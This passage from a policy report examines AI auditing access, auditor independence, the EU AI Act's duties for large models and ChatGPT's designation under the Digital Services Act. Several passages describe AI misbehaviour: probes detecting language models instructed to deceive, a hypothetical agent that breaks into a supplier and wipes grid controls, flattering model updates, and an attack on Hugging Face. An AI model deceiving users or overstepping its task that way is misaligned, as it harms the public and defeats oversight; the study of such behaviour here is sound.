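If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Seeing inside the model made little difference here, reducing the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

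This makes sense because the gap in approval rates depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor counts approvals, and the model approves about half of each group. With 50 applications from each group, the typical error in the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. With 5,000 from each, it falls to one point. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias may therefore gain more from being allowed to run many queries than from access to the model's internals.

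The second task was to detect a developer that fakes its model's answers. For each query, the researchers reported either the model's real answer or its answer to a different, chosen input. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With outputs alone it scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06, and the first layer another 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.7 is better than guessing but still a poor basis for accusing a company of fraud. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

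In the third task, the researchers used replies from language models that had either been honest or followed an instruction to deceive. With 3,000 examples but no access to the internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 from 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access improved the score by 0.21 on Mistral's model but by only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, where the probe could already detect most of the lies from the text alone.

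The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Training on more examples often made the probes slightly worse at detecting other kinds of lies, probably because they had learned features specific to one kind. An auditor looking for a kind of deception that nobody has seen before could easily be overconfident in such a tool.

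The results for cheating developers are also hard to apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it examined. No auditor could match that ratio with a commercial language model. The third task used much more realistic models but, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, covered only one audit question and used benchmark data. Their contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test questions, which makes the results look stronger than they are.

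The finding that compute mattered little for detecting lies refers only to the size of the probe. It doesn't cover the compute needed to run models or read transcripts. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of compute for that work and still couldn't check everything their agents wrote.

The experiments support basing an auditor's access on the question the audit is meant to answer. Giving every auditor white-box access would expose secrets unnecessarily in a fairness audit, but some kinds of cheating would be almost impossible to catch if auditors had only an API account.

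### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In January 2026, six months before the break-in, more than 40 researchers proposed a permanent system of audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts would check leading developers' safety and security claims, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The researchers wrote as individuals, but several work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could win business from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

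The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions. This partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection that a general-purpose model has no single purpose for an auditor to check it against, because an auditor can still check whether the company does what it says.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users; theft of models or data; and social effects, such as addiction and self-harm. It would cover many of the everyday harms that California's reporting law leaves out.

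Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI generally.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and takes a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.
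- **Levels 3 and 4** would take still less on trust. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is yet practical, so they call for research and trials.

Without such a scale, "independently audited" could mean anything from reading a company's summary to working inside the company for months. Audits are starting at a low level, and until level 4 becomes possible, even the best audit leaves some chance that the company has deceived the auditor.

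An audit can also go out of date quickly. An audit of GPT-4o in March 2025 would not have covered the next month's update, which made the model more flattering. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions. They would carry out extra reviews after major releases and incidents, and use automated checks to watch for changes in the API.

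This could begin without a new law. Governments could require audits of developers seeking public contracts, and insurers could require them of developers seeking cover. To make that work, the proposal recommends that national governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. It also recommends a programme to accredit auditors and a body to check their work, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

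If audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can decline them. The EU already requires yearly audits of the largest online services, and some proposals would have governments license private regulators for AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. According to Reuters, the accord did not specify how to carry out that evaluation.

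### Do trade secrets justify less access?

Companies reasonably fear that evaluators who learn how a model was trained could take that knowledge to a rival. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary API access to work out features of a model, extract its training data or train a competitor on its answers. But developers already accept that risk from millions of customers they don't know. A few named auditors under contract are easier to control, although they see more valuable information.

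Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to try to break into their computer systems. For AI, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Reuters reports that the AI companies have discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The first measure could make employees reluctant to speak openly. The second would be a serious problem if it applied to whole organisations, because there are few experienced ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which described 44 incidents, drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

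What an auditor may publish is a harder question. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made major redactions.

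The summer investigation suggests that a company can protect most of its secrets by making cuts before publication. The investigators read unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI then cut details such as the transcripts' exact length and many direct quotations. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive people, the company has a commercial reason to hide information the public needs. The company should not make the final decision about what to cut in such a case. A regulator, or an arbitrator chosen in advance, could read the full version and rule on any cut that the auditor disputes.

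OpenAI's next arrangement leaves that decision mostly with the company. On 16 November it announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from the inside. Depending on the task, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 days on site for the three summer investigators.

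The terms still fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

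thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it some other way, though it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm it. An employee who knows about a hidden problem could therefore point Apollo towards the evidence, but if there is no evidence beyond what employees remember, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

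### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. It can get the same result from honest auditors if it can hire several and publish only the report it likes. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows how hard independence is to achieve. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives evaluators access comparable to an employee's, at least in principle, and says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. But the two companies had already agreed to invest together in a centre to develop products based on Claude, and Accenture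 had agreed to help its clients try those products. Because Accenture earns money from Claude, it has a reason not to damage Claude's reputation.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said an evaluator should not be owned or governed by AI developers, should have no other significant business with them, and should not have its pay depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the requirement about other business. Anthropic is also paying for the work directly, which it justified by the work's urgency. It said the money should come from a shared fund or governments in the long run.

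METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also accepts free computing from the companies it studies. The footnote in the OpenAI report shows that an unpaid auditor can still feel pressure, because it needs the company to give it access again. Companies do sometimes refuse access. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

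Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait a set period before moving between auditors and developers, and that everyone use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for easy ones. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In a simple version, all large developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditor for each job. Developers could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. A public register that listed every audit before it began would stop companies from quietly dropping audits that went badly.

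Paying auditors from a fund would not guarantee them access, though. As long as a developer can refuse access, an auditor who wants to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Testers nobody invited

Researchers can test a model as ordinary customers without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts. To find out whether a model will give dangerous advice, a tester has to ask for it, which may break the company's rules. In March 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They said that rules meant to stop abuse were also holding back independent research, because testers feared bans or lawsuits. They asked for a legal and technical safe harbour, as Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії* reports, citing the *Washington Post*. That means a promise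 not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith research.

The suspension and reverse-engineering clauses in the companies' terms give testers some reason to worry. A university team that loses its account halfway through a study may be unable to finish it, even if the company never sues.

Companies can fairly reply that a request for help with a cyberattack looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and that criminals would claim to be researchers. So Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only testers who follow established good practice, without excusing anyone from liability for real harm. The conditions could include telling the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it, keeping harmful outputs private, and leaving other users' data alone.

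Uninvited testers cannot replace auditors inside the company. They would have learned little about the Hugging Face attack, because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But they are well placed to study the failures that ordinary users meet, such as unfair treatment or bad medical advice, and the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that testers can learn a lot from many queries without inside access. Free or discounted queries would help them as much as legal protection. At one cent a query, a test of 10,000 queries would cost $100, but repeating it daily for a year on five models would cost $182,500.

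Registration could spoil the test, however, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to researchers can give them better answers than everyone else. The second experiment suggests that outputs alone may not reveal this. A university association or public agency could keep the list of approved testers instead. Before closing a flagged account, the developer would ask that body whether the account belonged to a tester. Until then, the tester would look like any other customer.

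## The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models

In the EU, a regulator can demand access whether or not the developer agrees, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let outside investigators in and could negotiate the terms. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, but the regulator could not enforce them for the first year. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office.

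### How a model comes to carry extra duties

The Act has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's capabilities or reach, have heavier duties.

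Most models reach the second tier through computing power. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's. Engineers estimate the total for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and stay just below the line. With 120 billion parameters it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ and cross it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides.

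The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists that advises it. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The list also includes the model's reach, and *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions the number of business and end users. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but it sets no figure for private users.

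The reach criterion is the closest these rules come to a test of dependence. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a quarter of the compute threshold, yet thousands of firms could build their work around it. The bar for reach is fairly low, since 10,000 business users is equal to only 0.4% of OpenAI's business customers worldwide.

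Registrations are still a crude measure of dependence. Ten thousand firms that opened an account but don't use it would outweigh 500 hospitals that could not work without the model. If the Commission counted only direct customers, a model inside a popular accounting program might have a single business user, the program's maker. People can also download open-weight models without registering.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach, and it has had little need to, since the developers of the most widely used models tend to cross the compute threshold anyway. The Commission says it is reviewing that threshold. If it raised the threshold to California's level, some popular models could drop out of the second tier unless the Commission designated them for another reason.

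### What the developer must do

If the Commission designated a model because of its reach, the developer would take on duties that have little to do with reliability. The law, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires the developer to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

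The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By 2026 most of the relevant developers had signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

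Signatories first write a framework that sets out levels of risk and which levels they would accept. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), they must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it, and review it every year. They then assess each model against the framework. If the risk is unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until they have reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

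Every signatory must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The developer decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

The Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that after release, the developer must give several outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought. The developer also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith. This protection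 is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, but it covers only evaluators the developer has admitted.

A developer must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model, covering the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. It must update the report when something materially undermines those reasons, such as new tools, further training that makes the model more capable, or a serious incident. If a planned change calls for an update, the developer must finish updating the report before users get the change. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

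Few of the changes that annoyed users in 2025 and 2026 would have required a new report. Lowering Claude Code's default effort made the tool weaker, which doesn't undermine a claim that the model is safe. Retiring GPT-4o, if anything, removed a risk. An update like OpenAI's of April 2025, which made its model flatter users and came before these duties applied, is a harder case because flattery on that scale might count as harmful manipulation. But OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it probably would not have seen a reason to revise its report. The report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

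**Documents for deployers.** The Act gives "downstream providers", companies that build a model into their own AI systems, a right to information about what the model can and can't do. Under the Code, a developer must answer their requests within 14 days, keep its documents up to date and store old versions for ten years. Kyrychenko and colleagues read the definition as excluding companies that only put a simple interface on an unmodified model, although the Act's wording makes no such exception. If they are correct, a clinic's software supplier might have no right to these documents.

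A right to current documents is also much weaker than a right to notice. Suppose a developer changes a model on 20 August and a deployer, puzzled by its results, asks for information on 1 September. An answer on 15 September would meet the Code's deadline, but by then the deployer would have used the changed model for 26 days.

### The incident deadlines

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

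| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

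The order seems to follow how quickly a harm can spread, which would explain why a death comes third. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose on 1 March an agent built on a signatory's model is doing maintenance work for a regional electricity company. The agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get a password, then wipes the software that controls several substations. Part of the region loses power, and the company can't restore the old controls. On 4 March the electricity company sends its logs to the developer, which realises its model was responsible. The developer must report the damage to the grid by 6 March and the break-in by 9 March, though it could sensibly cover both in one report.

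On 12 March the developer learns that a patient died when their home ventilator stopped, and that several people were badly hurt in traffic accidents. It must report the death by 22 March and the injuries by 27 March. If it sent its first report on 6 March, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

These rules cover much more than California's. A developer must report even a single death, without having to show that the model deceived anyone or that 50 people were hurt. If a patient in the EU died in the way that Bowen Wan's parents allege she did, the developer would have to report the death within ten days of suspecting that the model's advice was to blame. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also fits the five-day category far more easily than any of California's four categories.

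However, a developer must learn about an incident before it can report it, and the family of someone who followed bad medical advice may never contact the developer. Under the Code, signatories should look at sources such as news and police reports, and tell users and deployers about any channel for reporting incidents. A hiring tool that rejects good candidates would be reportable if it broke discrimination law, but not if it was only inaccurate. An update that made a model worse at writing code would not be reportable.

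The reporting rules also leave out most near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison of EU and Californian rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way of adding together related incidents that are each too small to report. The Code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that the developer is already reporting.

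All these reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The developer doesn't have to tell other deployers, so a hospital might not learn that the model it uses had just damaged a power grid.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, with help from outside experts. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum.

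Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". It expected to intensify these dialogues after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough. It does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a recall under these rules yet.

There is a good case for starting with dialogues, because the methods for testing these models are still changing and a developer may explain a weakness more freely in a meeting than in reply to a formal demand. But the dialogues are private, so a deployer can't tell whether the AI Office found a problem with a model or whether the developer fixed it.

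The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A recall is the strongest power, but it would also hurt the people who rely on the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a US government order that unintentionally had the effect of a recall in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide only on 1 July, 19 days later.

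The government's order was based on export controls, whereas the EU would have to follow the AI Act's own procedures. Those procedures do not specify what happens to a business that is using the model when a recall takes effect. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance in the US, Europe and Asia and found binding rules on stopping an AI system in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could restart.

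The more European hospitals and firms depend on a model, the harder it is for the AI Office to order it off the market. The developer knows this, which weakens the threat of a recall. The AI Office could more easily fine the developer or order it to restrict one dangerous function. To make the threat of a recall credible, the AI Office could ask the largest deployers to show that they have a tested fallback.

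### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers or reduce the AI Office's powers over them.

It did make the AI Office the only authority that enforces the Act against an AI system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on. If a French retailer builds its own chatbot on the same model, the French authorities supervise the chatbot.

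For the products it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises binding, and it must publish those decisions and its decisions on breaches. It can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. Inspectors can therefore question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT without the kind of agreement that METR needed, but only on premises in the EU and only in connection with the AI Act's rules for such products.

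The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which made the Code less likely to become compulsory. The European Union explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

### Who can complain

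A downstream provider can complain formally about the developer of a model it uses. *Article 89* requires the complaint to describe the facts, identify the rule the downstream provider thinks the developer has broken and explain why. This is hard for a company whose product fails after an unannounced update, because the Act contains no general rule against such updates. The company could still complain that the developer's documents were out of date or that the developer had ignored a request for information.

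The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). The second ground could cover a widely used model below the compute threshold. The panel has 60 independent members and first met in 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

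People who work with a developer can report violations to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool. This may be the most valuable channel, since only insiders know what a model report leaves out. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, but an employee can report directly to the AI Office.

Ordinary users can do much less. The AI Office has a complaint tool for the public, but the European Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A ChatGPT user could report that the app manipulates people in a way the Act bans, but if she thinks OpenAI tested the model badly, she can't file the kind of complaint a downstream provider can. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a product, the Office must answer within four months, even if the answer is no, but the Act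 sets no such deadline for answering a user.

A successful complaint would not restore her account, bring back a retired model or pay for her losses. The Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. For everything else, she depends on her contract and other laws.

### How rare these duties are

Most countries that depend on these models have no comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that influence how people use AI but where no developer of the most advanced models is based. They looked for duties to assess systemic risk, ways to evaluate models, bans on dangerous conduct or capabilities, and incident reporting.

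Sixteen of the 20 deal with at least three of the four, and 11 deal with all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and most of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on the businesses that use AI or the platforms that carry it.

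The survey excludes the United States and China by design, so it does not show that the EU is unique. It also counts provisions, which is a poor guide to how well they are enforced. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding duties for developers, so the situation there may soon change. For now, a firm in most of the surveyed countries has no local regulator that can make OpenAI or Google test a model.

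A country outside the EU might still benefit from the EU's rules. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documents only to its European customers, because writing extra documents costs little compared with training the model. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each view is plausible for different duties. A developer that makes its model less useful to hackers to satisfy the AI Office will probably sell that version elsewhere, but it has no similar reason to answer a Brazilian deployer's questions within 14 days.

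### Objections from industry

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the company wouldn't sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint has some force, since a signatory accepts detailed commitments without a guarantee that they satisfy the law. The second matters less than it seems to. By not signing, Meta avoids the Code's extra detail, but if it trains a model above the threshold and sells it in the EU, the Act still requires it to evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

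Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow the release of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. The effect on releases should be limited, because no official has to approve a model first and the full report can arrive three weeks late. A planned change that makes a model more dangerous could face a delay, which is the rule's purpose. The law requires the AI Office to keep trade secrets confidential. Every extra reader still adds some risk, but sharing the information allows a check by someone the developer did not choose.

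More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. The EU gave them much of what they wanted on high-risk uses, but it kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, where the heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies.

Wang and colleagues' objection that computing power is a poor guide to harm is harder to answer. The threshold's main advantage is that it is easy to check before anyone has used a model, so a developer can know during training that it will need to comply. Reach can't be used this way because nobody knows in advance how many customers a model will attract. But it could determine which duties continue after release, and Annex XIII already gives the Commission criteria for that.

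Other critics think the rules are too lenient. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves and divides enforcement between too many authorities. They also say that lawmakers wrote it for AI that stays much the same after release, while agents act on their own in settings nobody tested. The electricity example fits this criticism. The developer might truthfully report that the model had passed its tests, the company that built the agent might have followed its instructions, and the AI Office would learn of the danger two days after the developer did.

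Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that the EU can enforce such rules against American developers. He points to repeated delays and to a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic priority. He would prefer that countries without leading developers regulate how people use AI. He is right about delays to the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed. The model rules will be tested when a dialogue fails and the AI Office must either issue a formal order or drop the matter.

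## ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the EU Digital Services Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on how much computing power went into training a model. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, instead applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot under those rules, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). OpenAI must now assess the harm that ChatGPT could do, submit to a yearly outside audit and give researchers access to some of its data. It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover.

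### How a chatbot became a search engine

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT without search. ChatGPT search had passed the threshold by October 2025, when OpenAI reported 120.4 million users, but the Commission did not decide that a chatbot could be a search engine until ten months later.

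The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The European Commission's published reasoning for applying this definition to ChatGPT is very short. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and the full press release state that ChatGPT answers prompts partly by searching the web and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had made a fuller case in February, arguing that "any format" includes a written answer as well as a list of links.

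The word "intermediary" is harder to apply, because an intermediary carries or stores other people's information, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. The law professor Joan Barata raised this problem in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, saying that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the Act's three main categories. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. This reading seems too broad, because it would also make hosts of many websites that remember their customers. No court has ruled on the question, and OpenAI did not contest the label, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

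The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have helped OpenAI, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's answers were somebody else's content. The choice also affects users, because the Act provides some rights to complain and to use outside dispute bodies only for platforms.

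Other companies have fought designation by disputing their user numbers. Stripchat, an adult site, reported about 31 million monthly users after excluding the 49% of visitors who left after one page. The Commission rejected the exclusion and counted about 62 million. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). A similar argument would not help OpenAI much, because its count would have to fall by more than 70% to avoid designation.

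The Act's threshold of 45 million users is a better measure of reach than computing power, but user counts don't measure how much society relies on a model. A model that ran in every European hospital could stay well below the threshold.

### What OpenAI must do, and by when

The main duties are to:

- assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on them
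- reduce the risks it finds
- pay for an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to internal data
- publish reports on content moderation twice a year and keep a public archive of advertisements
- offer an alternative to any recommendations based on profiling users.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model developers.

The Commission set OpenAI's deadline at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". This fits the end-of-December date in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), but not the end-of-November date in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026). In early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a risk assessment, and it did not yet have to. The Commission made its first designations in April 2023, and the first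 audit reports came out in the last quarter of 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first audit report would come out in the first half of 2028.

The risk assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, effects on children, and users' physical and mental well-being. It could include many of the everyday harms that California's reporting law leaves out, such as dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, would also fall within its scope, though OpenAI probably would not have thought the update important enough to assess before release. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that frequent model updates will make these assessments harder than they are for older services, and that companies have little guidance.

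Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects users to gain from more transparency and perhaps more control over personalisation. But he warns in The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС* that badly chosen changes to reduce risks could restrict users' freedom of expression and access to information. A model that refused to discuss any election would be less likely to spread false claims about candidates, but it would also be less useful to voters.

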